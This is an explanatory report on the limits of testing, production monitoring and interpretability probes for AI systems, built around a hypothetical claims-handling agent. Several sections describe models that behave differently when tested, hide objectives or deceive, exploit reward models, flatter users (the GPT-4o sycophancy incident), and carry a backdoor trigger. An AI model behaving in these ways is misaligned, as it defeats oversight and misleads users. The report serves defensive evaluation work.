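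A person with good reasons for confidence before the test could reasonably end up more confident, but such reasons are hard to find for software. One possible reason is the developer's record. If the developer's last five products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a six in seven chance of doing so. This estimate assumes the new product is like the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs.

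Bridge builders can load a beam more heavily than any traffic will and infer that it will hold lighter loads. This inference doesn't work for software, which fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under too much stress. A program or language model that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one.

Self-driving cars don't need to be as reliable as flight software, but tests still can't easily show that they are safe enough. Human drivers in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula for failure-free trials to this rate. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Because self-driving cars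 will sometimes kill people, testers would also need to measure their actual death rate. If it were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough for a similar comparison.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has since driven over 100 million miles without a human driver. But it drove many of those miles while carrying passengers, so much of the evidence came from cars already in service.

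The insurer has an easier task. Its limit is one wrongful refusal per 1,000 claims, and one employee could work out the correct decisions for 3,000 old claims in about seven months. So testing can support a modest conclusion about ordinary errors if the test claims resemble the claims the agent will meet and the agent behaves the same way with both, though either condition can fail.

### When test cases differ from real ones

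Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment. The same operating system may crash often at one site and hardly ever at another. When they wrote, nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

Epic, an American company that sells software for hospital records, built a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it. Epic developed the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

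*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level studied, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the alert level, but this would cause even more false alarms.

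Epic's model was a fairly simple statistical formula, and the company has since revised it, so the study provides little evidence about how well today's medical AI predicts sepsis. It does show that a test on hundreds of thousands of cases can mislead people about how a system will perform elsewhere. The rule of three would not have prevented this, because it accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled. An AUROC also depends on which patients researchers include, how they define sepsis, and how early they require the warning.

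The insurer could make a similar mistake by testing the agent only on straightforward claims. Staff need to know the right answer to each test claim, so they might leave out disputes and incomplete files. Suppose these make up 10% of real claims, and the agent gets 1 in 50 of them wrong but only 1 in 5,000 of the rest. It then has a 55% chance of passing a test on 3,000 straightforward claims without a mistake. In use, it would make about 400 bad decisions a year on the disputed and incomplete claims and 36 on the others, more than twice the maximum suggested by the error-free test.

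Choosing test claims at random from everything the insurer receives would fix this, although staff would have to spend longer on the messy ones. But these would still be past claims, and future claims may differ. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that people may change their behaviour in response to a system once it is in use. The people who wrote the insurer's old claims expected a human to read them, and claimants may write differently for an AI agent. Vadlamani et al. also note that a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system, which can fail in how it collects data or how its parts fit together. If the insurer tests the agent on neatly scanned files, it won't discover that the upload page cuts off the last photograph.

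Another problem with public benchmark scores is that the questions may have been in the model's training data. Barez and colleagues report that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. The insurer's old claims are much better test material, as long as the AI company hasn't trained on them.

### Equal scores, different models

Even a representative test may not show which of several quite different models the insurer has. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere.

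One of their examples is an epidemic. In a simple mathematical model, the early growth rate is the number of people each patient infects per day, minus the fraction of patients who recover per day. Suppose patients with one disease infect 0.5 people a day and are ill for four days, so the growth rate is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Patients with another disease infect 0.35 people a day and are ill for ten days, so the growth rate is 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. The early case counts look identical. But each patient infects two people in the first epidemic and 3.5 in the second, so if nobody takes precautions, the first eventually reaches about 80% of the population and the second about 97%. A forecaster with only the early counts can fit both versions of the model perfectly and cannot choose between them.

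Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this, and their training involves chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on degraded images, such as pixelated ones. They found a similar pattern in models for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina. Copies with similar scores on the standard test differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

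Barez and colleagues describe the same danger in terms of mechanisms. Two models can give identical answers even though one relies on features that will keep working and the other on a shortcut. For example, one version of the claims agent might recognise storm damage from the pattern of missing tiles, while another relies on the words "storm" and "gale" in the claimant's account. Both would do well if nearly everyone with storm damage used those words. The second would go wrong when a claimant wrote in poor English, or when a dishonest claimant learned to use those words.

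To tell the two versions apart, the insurer would need test claims in which the shortcut and the real evidence lead to different conclusions, such as photographs of a wrecked roof with an account that never mentions the weather. More claims of the same kind as before wouldn't help. D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing such stress tests around what the system must do in use. These tests can be very informative, but only about weaknesses that someone has thought of. The insurer would also have to repeat them whenever the AI company retrained the model, since a new version with the same average score could have learned a different shortcut.

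### When a system behaves differently in a test

Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so their results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Even a machine that isn't intelligent can behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and reduce their pollution only then. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of a manipulated test. An official laboratory could have tested those cars 3,000 more times and got a clean result each time. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

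### Claims that something is absent

Many of the claims people most want to verify about an AI system are *absence claims*, such as that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive its users. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can't establish these claims, however well designed. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one, so the results can't show which one was tested.

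The strength of this argument depends on how often a hidden objective would show up in tests. Suppose that, before testing, the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent has one. If the objective would show up in one test in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests reduce that chance to about 0.05%. If it would show up in one test in 100,000, they reduce it only to 0.97%. If it would never show up in a test, the chance stays at 1% however many clean tests the insurer runs.

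Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They think ordinary testing is often adequate for narrower claims. Their main division follows, with examples from the claims agent added.

| Type of claim | Example | Is behavioural evidence enough, according to Seth and Sankarapu? |
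|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or robustness | The agent refuses similar claims from two postcodes at nearly the same rate | Yes |
| Presence of a capability | The agent can read a handwritten invoice | Yes |
| Absence of a hidden objective | The agent isn't pursuing some aim besides settling claims correctly | No |
| Absence of deception | The agent never deliberately gives claimants a false reason | No |

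The claim in the second row is the best supported, because an agent that reads a handwritten invoice has shown that it can do so. Showing that a model *lacks* a capability is harder, since the testers may not have found the instructions that bring it out.

The first row is less secure than the table suggests. Submitting the same claim from two postcodes and comparing the results is a good test for bias if the agent treats test claims like any others, but an agent that recognised the test could hide a bias as easily as an objective. Pollution from a car is easy to measure, and Volkswagen still built cars that concealed it. Tests can also only establish robustness to the changes they specify, because underspecified models can differ from one another under changes that nobody tested. The value of a test therefore often depends on whether the system could tell that it was being tested, and whether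 anything in its training or design would make it act differently in a test. Seth and Sankarapu's division is still a sensible starting point, because a hidden objective might itself give a model a reason to hide it, while a bias usually wouldn't.

### Do laws really demand proof of absence?

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary commitments on AI. For each, they compared the model access that its accepted evidence seemed to require with the access independent evaluators usually get. They conclude that the two did not match for every type of claim in any of the 21. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and a questionnaire, came closest, because its claims are mostly narrow ones that outsiders can check.

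This part of their case is weaker because they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts, and their ratings rest partly on judgements about what the texts presuppose. California's SB 53, for example, requires the developers of the most advanced models to report how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report is meaningful only if developers can establish that certain dangerous properties are absent. But a company can describe its tests honestly without claiming that they prove this, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that many of these rules deliberately ask for a documented process rather than proof of an outcome. Their title therefore overstates what governments demand, although their point about evidence doesn't depend on it. If the AI company told the insurer that its model had no hidden objectives and had only test results to support this,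 the claim would be fragile whether or not a law required it.

### Objections to the argument

One of five objections Seth and Sankarapu address is that better tests could give useful probability bounds if developers combined them with a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Aviation and medical devices already work in a similar way. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the tests would still measure only what a model does in a test, and that aviation has better-known ways of failing, within limits set by physics.

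Their reply holds for a model that hides perfectly, but it is less convincing if models sometimes slip up. Better tests might then raise the chance of a slip from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, which would make a great difference in the example above. Seth and Sankarapu cite evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use, but that evidence doesn't show how consistently models could conceal something. Nobody can test flight software to the level it needs either, which makes aviation an awkward comparison for both sides. Confidence in flight software has to rest partly on how engineers design and check it, and neural networks offer much less of that kind of evidence.

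Another objection is that evaluators just need more access to models. Seth and Sankarapu respond that the access companies now grant voluntarily mostly lets evaluators observe more behaviour. Their response seems right for hidden properties, because more conversations with a model that hides its objective perfectly would produce more of the same results.

Seth and Sankarapu would therefore like evaluators to look at evidence from inside the model as well. Evaluators would use a *probe* (a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activity), alter parts of that activity to see what changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. Two of the objections concern this proposal. One is that the methods are too immature, and the other is that they might merely replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. Seth and Sankarapu consider the second the strongest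 objection. In response, they propose starting with a voluntary trial, requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree, and asking developers for narrower claims if the trial fails.

That is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Three methods can agree because they share a mistake. The trial would test claims about behavior, of the form "the model reliably does X in context C". The plan's example is refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Even a completely successful trial would therefore leave open whether internal evidence can show that a model has no hidden objective.

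Seth and Sankarapu also list results that would change their minds, including evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release, within two or three years, by studying behaviour alone. This would be hard to confirm, because evaluators wouldn't know how many objectives they had missed. Researchers can test this by training hidden objectives into some models and counting how many the evaluators find, although planted objectives might be easier to detect than those that arise by accident.

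The remaining objection is that people should stop trying to prove what a model is like and instead arrange its use so that the risk is acceptable even if the model has bad aims. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this answers a different question, since laws often concern the model itself. That reply is fair for a company that has to satisfy such a law, but less persuasive for the insurer, which mainly wants to avoid harm and already has one such safeguard, a daily limit on payments. The limit does nothing about wrongful refusals, so the insurer still needs to notice them once the agent is in use.

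## What do routine checks and monitoring catch?

Monitoring means measuring a system while it is in use, which lets the insurer see how the claims agent handles real claims instead of test ones. It can reveal faults that no test covered, and faults that began after the tests, such as those caused by a bad update. How much it reveals depends on what people measure, what they compare it with, and how soon they learn the right answers.

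### The monitoring loop

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, ranging from academic papers to the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. They divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. For the insurer's water-damage claims, a similar loop might go like this:

1. *Baseline.* The agent refused 6% of water-damage claims last year, and the insurer treats this as normal.
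2. *Signal.* Every week, software calculates the percentage of these claims that the agent refused.
3. *Threshold.* The insurer decides that anything above 9% needs attention.
4. *Alert.* One week the figure reaches 14%, and the software sends a message to a named employee.
5. *Diagnosis.* She reads thirty of the refusals and finds that most of them misstate the cover for burst pipes. The policy file that the agent reads has lost a page.
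6. *Response.* The insurer holds all water-damage refusals until it has restored the page, then reopens the claims that the agent refused in the meantime.

A loop like this detects departures from the baseline, so it can't detect a fault that was already there when the insurer set the baseline. If the agent has wrongly refused tenants' claims since its first day, those refusals are part of the normal 6%. If the insurer updates the baseline every month, the loop can also miss a gradual change. Refusals could rise by 0.3 percentage points a month, from 6% to 9.6% in a year, without ever looking unusual next to the month before.

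People can also disagree about what to compare. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program used in American criminal courts to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found racial disparities in how often it wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend. The developer, relying on the same data, replied that the program met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same thing for every group. The insurer could likewise compare how often the agent refuses tenants and homeowners, or how often it refuses them wrongly.

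Practitioners find these early steps difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects problems from 87 papers and three workshops. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report lists baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice. The last step is also a problem. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The report records what experts said and wrote, so it doesn't show how common each problem is.

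### What to watch at each layer

Naveed and colleagues sort the things people monitor into five layers. The table applies them to the claims agent.

| Layer | A possible fault | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The upload page cuts off the last photograph | Counts of missing or unreadable files; drift statistics |
| Model outputs | After an update, the agent misreads a clause | Fixed regression tests; human review of a sample |
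| The agent's sequence of actions | The agent refuses a claim without opening the policy | Rules applied to the log of its steps |
| Infrastructure | Some claims go to a wrongly configured server | Response times and error rates; test claims sent through the live servers |
| Real-world outcomes | Families go without money they should have received | Appeals, complaints and follow-up calls |

None of the 94 sources covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. These gaps make diagnosis harder, because a fault in one layer often shows up in another. The missing photograph is an input fault, but the insurer may first notice it as a rise in refusals.

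Monitoring only one layer of a system can also be falsely reassuring. An agent could pay the right amount after opening another customer's file, and this would show up only in a log of its steps. Infrastructure metrics can look normal while decisions get worse, because a wrong refusal returned in two seconds still counts as a fast response with no error.

Rao and colleagues instead sort monitoring by purpose. Their six categories cover whether the system still works, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and what wider effects it has. Interaction with people made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected it. For the insurer, this category would include checking whether the six staff still read the files before approving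 the agent's recommendations.

A *regression test* runs the same cases repeatedly to see whether anything has changed. The insurer might keep 500 old claims with known answers and send them through the agent every night. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a few decisions will change even if nobody has touched the system. If four decisions usually change each night and tonight 40 do, something has probably happened, perhaps an update that the AI company didn't announce.

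Such a test is good at detecting broad changes but poor at detecting rare errors. If the rate of wrongful refusals doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the expected number among 500 test claims rises only from 0.5 to 1, which is too small a change to notice.

### A drift test with numbers

A drift test compares recent data with data from a reference period. It doesn't need the right answers, so the insurer can run it as soon as claims arrive.

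If the type of roof damage that the agent handles badly normally makes up 1% of claims, the insurer would expect about 38.5 such claims in a week with 3,850 claims. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of √(3,850 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 6.2. The insurer could set its threshold three standard deviations above the expected number, at 38.5 + 3 × 6.2 ≈ 57. If claims arrive independently, the number will exceed 57 by chance in only about one week in 500.

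In the stormy winter described earlier, 8,000 of these claims arrived over 16 weeks. If they came in evenly, at 500 a week, the test would raise an alert in the first week. The alert would give staff a reason to check the agent's decisions, though it wouldn't show that any were wrong. The agent wrongly refuses 1 in 20 of these claims, so a review of 60 would find three wrongful refusals on average and would have less than a 5% chance of finding none. If people then took over all the roof claims, the agent would make about 25 wrongful refusals of this type instead of 400. However, at 20 minutes a claim, 500 claims a week would take 167 hours, which is full-time work for more than four people.

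This is close to the best case for a drift test. With more data, the same test reacts to changes that don't matter. Over a year of 200,000 claims, three standard deviations is only about 133 claims, so a rise from 1% to 1.07% would trigger an alert. Claims also don't arrive independently, because one storm damages many roofs, so the false alarm rate will be higher than the formula gives. Naveed and colleagues note that seasonal variation can be hard to tell apart from real drift. If the insurer runs 50 such tests a week, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a false alarm, it should expect one about every ten weeks.

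A drift test can also miss a change completely. A court ruling that widens the meaning of "storm damage" changes the right answer for some claims without changing the claims themselves. Researchers call this *concept drift*, and only two of the 94 sources monitored it.

### Reviews and late results

To detect concept drift, someone has to compare the agent's decisions with the right answers. The insurer's staff already do this for about eleven random claims a day, or 330 a month. Suppose the rate of wrongful refusals suddenly rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Before the rise, staff would find about one every three months, and the chance of finding three in a single month would be about 1 in 200, so three in a month is a sensible threshold for an alert. After the rise, they would have about a two in three chance of reaching that threshold in the first month, but the agent would wrongly refuse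 about 165 claims in that time.

One month's reviews also give a very imprecise estimate. If staff find one wrongful refusal in 330 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly total is about 15 to 3,400. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that monitoring is therefore a statistical problem. They want monitors to estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, while accounting for noisy observations and for answers that arrive late or never.

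Successful appeals show which refusals were wrong without the insurer having to work out the right answers in advance, but they take about four months, so recent performance looks better than it is. By the end of June, January's refusals might have led to 40 successful appeals and May's to five, only because the families refused in May have had less time. The insurer should compare how many appeals succeeded within a month of each group of refusals, or wait until both groups have had four months.

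Naveed and colleagues point out that corrective action can also remove evidence of an agent's mistakes. If staff overturn a suspicious refusal before the family hears about it, the family won't appeal. Appeals would then fall even if the agent were making as many mistakes as before, so the insurer should count overturned refusals as well as appeals.

People often use a faster signal, or proxy, while they wait. The insurer might count how many refused claimants phone within a week. This helps only if calls predict successful appeals, which the insurer can check on older claims. The insurer could also ask claimants directly, but a participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy.

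### Rare failures and thousands of alerts

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agent's decisions is a serious error, such as a refusal that leaves a family without a safe place to live. That is 20 a year. The insurer buys a monitor, a separate program that flags suspicious decisions for staff to check. It flags 90% of the serious errors and 1% of other decisions.

| | Seriously wrong | Other decisions | Total |
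|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 2,000 | 2,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 197,980 | 197,982 |
| Total | 20 | 199,980 | 200,000 |

Only 1 alert in 112 is about a serious failure. The monitor wrongly flags 1% of decisions without a serious failure, but there are so many of these that false alarms far outnumber correct alerts.

Checking the monitor's alerts is still much better than reviewing claims at random. By the rule of three, staff would need to review about 30,000 random claims to have a 95% chance of seeing one serious failure, which would take seven and a half years at 4,000 reviews a year. Checking the alerts takes about half as many reviews a year and could find 18 serious failures in that time.

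That number assumes staff recognise every serious failure the monitor flags. They would see five or six alerts a day, but a real one only about every three weeks. Bainbridge thought people did this sort of watching badly. If staff dismissed half of the real alerts, the insurer would catch nine serious failures instead of 18. *Alert fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention because most alerts are false, is a common complaint in the literature that Naveed and colleagues reviewed.

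The insurer could make the monitor stricter. Suppose it flagged only 60% of the seriously wrong decisions and 0.1% of the others. Staff would get 212 alerts a year, and about 1 in 18 would be real. They would probably check each alert more carefully, but the monitor would miss eight serious failures instead of two. Which setting is better depends on how staff respond to alerts, and the insurer can learn that only by trying both.

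The insurer also has to find out whether the monitor catches 90% of serious failures. If staff confirm 18 in a year, the insurer can't tell whether the agent made 20 or 60, because the monitor didn't flag the rest. The random reviews are too few to help, since 4,000 of them would include 0.4 serious failures on average. The insurer could mix 100 deliberately wrong decisions into the agent's output and count how many the monitor flags, but this would test only the kinds of mistake someone had thought of.

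The monitor for a text-producing system is often another language model, which may share that system's weaknesses. Other monitors use probes, which the insurer would need the AI company's help to run.

### How much evidence is there that monitoring works?

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources. Sixteen reported what practitioners do and struggle with, and the other 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method on stored data or in another controlled setting, and only nine evaluated it on a system in actual use.

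This doesn't show that most monitoring fails. It partly reflects the decision to include sellers' websites, which rarely publish experiments. Academic and other sources differed greatly:

| Sources presenting a method or tool | Total | No evaluation | Evaluated in live production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic publications | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| Other sources, mostly tool websites | 54 | 42 | 1 |

A third of the academic publications therefore had a live evaluation, much better than nine in 78. But academic work mostly concerns older kinds of model that classify things or predict numbers. All the literature on whether agents carry out their tasks correctly came from non-academic sources. An insurer looking for a way to monitor an agent that handles claims would mostly find sellers' assertions about their own products. One company, for example, reported monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs,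 which shows that its software runs at a large scale but not that it finds faults.

Even the evaluations mostly measured how well and how quickly monitors detected problems. Few measured whether anyone was better off as a result. The Danish trial of pulse oximeters showed that better detection doesn't guarantee better outcomes.

Medical AI has a similar gap. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective post-market surveillance study, which is planned in advance to follow how a device performs once it is on sale. Manufacturers may do monitoring that the documents don't mention, but a hospital that relies on the documents would usually find no such study.

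### A fault that users liked

Two AI companies have published accounts of faults that their own checks missed. The companies chose what to include, but both admit to mistakes that outsiders could not easily have discovered.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model too ready to agree with people. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

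Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results despite the testers' unease, and released the update.

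OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the problem, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days could have exposed a very large number of people to the problem.

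The A/B test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI's A/B tests also use those ratings to judge whether an update is an improvement, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in the test because of its fault. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but no more informative about sycophancy.

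The insurer would make the same mistake if it judged its agent mainly by claimants' satisfaction. An agent that paid every doubtful claim would get excellent ratings. People who checked its decisions against the policy would find the overpayments, because their judgement doesn't depend on whether the claimant was pleased.

OpenAI has said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. The new tests should help with sycophancy, but letting testers block a release matters more for faults that nobody has named yet. It will also delay some good updates, since testers can feel uneasy about a harmless change in tone.

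### Three faults at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. The models' weights hadn't changed, but in August and early September 2025 some users got worse answers.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% went to the wrong servers. The second fault began on 25 August and sometimes made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. The third began in late August, when a change to the code that selects each token triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, a program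 that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes made the system discard the most likely token.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed a decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual mixture of praise and complaints. Anthropic didn't have enough reports to open an investigation until late August.

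A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can easily go unnoticed in an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 70% of those sent to the wrong server. (Anthropic doesn't give such figures.) In a test of 1,000 questions, eight would go to the wrong server, and the expected score would fall by 1.6 questions. Nobody would notice that drop, because the standard deviation from chance alone is about 9.5 questions. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the expected score would fall by 32 questions, which would be noticeable.

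Sorting the results by server would reveal the fault much earlier. Of 10,000 questions, 80 would go to the wrong server, and the model would get about 56 of those right instead of 72, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But someone would have to think to sort by server, and the test questions would have to take the same route as real requests. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

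The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests, because each person sends many messages. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than others, which helps explain why the complaints were so contradictory.

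Privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Weakening those rules would make faults easier to find but would also expose the private conversations of users who had no problem. The same conflict came up at the NIST workshops. An insurer faces less of this conflict because its staff already need to read claims to settle them.

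### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Users noticed a drop in Claude's quality weeks before Anthropic knew what was causing it. Reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the routine change that made the first fault much worse, but engineers didn't immediately connect the reports to the change. They were dealing with three faults that had different symptoms on different models and platforms.

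The most common difficulty in the literature that Naveed and colleagues reviewed is locating the cause of a fault among a system's many parts, which 31 sources report. Software usually detects problems and sends alerts, while people still do most of the investigating. A better detector therefore won't necessarily speed up repairs, and it could add to the backlog of alerts to investigate.

A company can sometimes fix a problem it doesn't understand by restoring an earlier version, which engineers call a *rollback*. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o while it was still trying to understand what had gone wrong with the new one. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

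Rollback works without a diagnosis if a reversible change introduced the fault and the earlier version still suits present conditions. Both were true of GPT-4o. Anthropic's first fault was harder to fix this way because two changes had contributed to it. If engineers had undone only the 29 August change, the share of misdirected requests would presumably have fallen back to around 0.8%, and they might have thought the problem was solved.

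Sometimes there is no change to the agent to undo. The agent is the same in the stormy winter as it was in the summer, and last year's version would misjudge the same roofs. An earlier version would also apply the old meaning of "storm damage" after the court ruling. In both cases, the insurer must have people handle the affected claims, or pause the agent, until someone has corrected it.

Undoing a change can also cause a new problem if nobody fully understands what the change did. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for an occasional error in selecting tokens. In August 2025, they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, which then began to affect users.

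The insurer can prepare for a rollback without knowing anything about the model's internals. It can keep earlier copies of its own instructions and policy files, but it needs the AI company to keep the previous version of the model available for some time after each update. It should also record which version made each decision. Restoring the old version stops new mistakes, but the families whom the faulty version refused won't get their money until someone reopens their claims.

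A rollback also removes any improvements in the new version. OpenAI's update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Testing the changes one at a time might therefore not show which ones OpenAI could safely bring back.

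## Does a partial view of the model's internals make operation safer?

The insurer's tests, reviews and appeals all concern what the agent does. The AI company can also see what happens inside the model while it handles a claim. The company can't explain most of what it sees, so this access is useful only if the small part it can explain is enough to catch or prevent mistakes.

### How a probe works

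Suppose the AI company wants to know when the agent is describing a photograph it can't make out. It could train a probe on the model's internal activity:

1. Staff label 2,000 old claims, half with a readable photograph and half with an unreadable one.
2. The company runs each claim through the model and records the activity at one layer, which is a list of several thousand numbers for each token.
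3. A program finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high when the photograph is unreadable and low when it is readable.
4. The company chooses a threshold and checks the probe on claims it didn't use for training.

If the activity were two numbers instead of thousands, the weights might be 0.5 and −1. If the activity on a new claim is 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻¹), converts this to a 73% chance that the photograph is unreadable. The model has to compute the activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

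An accurate probe shows that a property can be worked out from the model's activity, but not that the model uses the property to produce its output. A probe could probably tell whether a claimant rents or owns their home, even if tenancy had no effect on the agent's decisions, because the model processes a form that includes this information. A probe trained to detect unreadable photographs might also be detecting an old phone app instead, if most of those photographs came from it.

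### Testing for a cause

To find out whether part of the model's internal activity affects the output, researchers have to change that part. They can switch it off, or they can replace it with activity from another run, a method called *activation patching*.

Suppose the agent refuses a tenant's claim but pays an identical claim from a homeowner. The insurer can discover this difference just by submitting both claims. To locate it inside the model, the AI company can rerun the tenant's claim and replace the activity at one layer with the activity recorded there for the homeowner's claim. If the agent now pays, something at that layer affects the decision. Repeating this for other layers and words narrows the search.

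Barez and colleagues describe how engineers could use a similar search to repair a model. In their invented example, a model reveals an administrator's password whenever a secret trigger word appears. The engineers scramble the model's input until it no longer reveals the password, then restore the original activity one layer at a time. They edit the weights at the layer whose restoration does most to bring the password back. Early versions of such editing damaged the model's other abilities, but newer versions do much less damage.

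A correct experiment can still mislead people when a behaviour has several causes. Suppose the agent refuses a claim if either of two pathways detects late reporting, one by comparing dates and the other by responding to an apology for the delay. If a researcher switches off the date pathway for a late claimant who apologised, the agent still refuses, so she may conclude that dates don't matter. If the claimant didn't apologise, the agent pays, so she may conclude that the date pathway is the only cause. To rule out such mistakes, she would have to test combinations of parts, and 20 candidate parts have over a million combinations.

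She also needs to make a random change of similar size as a control. Forcing a model's activity to unusual values can disrupt it in many ways, so a changed answer means little unless the random change has less effect.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and other researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models overrate recipes with chocolate. The researchers then tested whether auditors could find the model's objective.

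Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

Seth and Sankarapu cite this exercise as evidence for looking inside models. It is good evidence that access helps, but the successful teams, unlike the fourth, could both study the model's internals and search the documents used to teach it about reward models. The exercise therefore doesn't show how much the internals contributed. It also involved only one model, with a planted objective.

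Seth and Sankarapu also report that probes have distinguished honest from strategically deceptive answers with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. They caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These are strong results, but a 1% false alarm rate would give the insurer about as many false alarms as the monitor described earlier. The researchers also knew which answers in their scenarios were deceptive, and no such labelled examples exist for an objective that nobody has thought of.

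### Probes in everyday use

By early 2026, two large AI companies had published results for probes designed to monitor their commercial models. Both companies were trying to detect misuse by users, and they could collect plenty of labelled examples of it.

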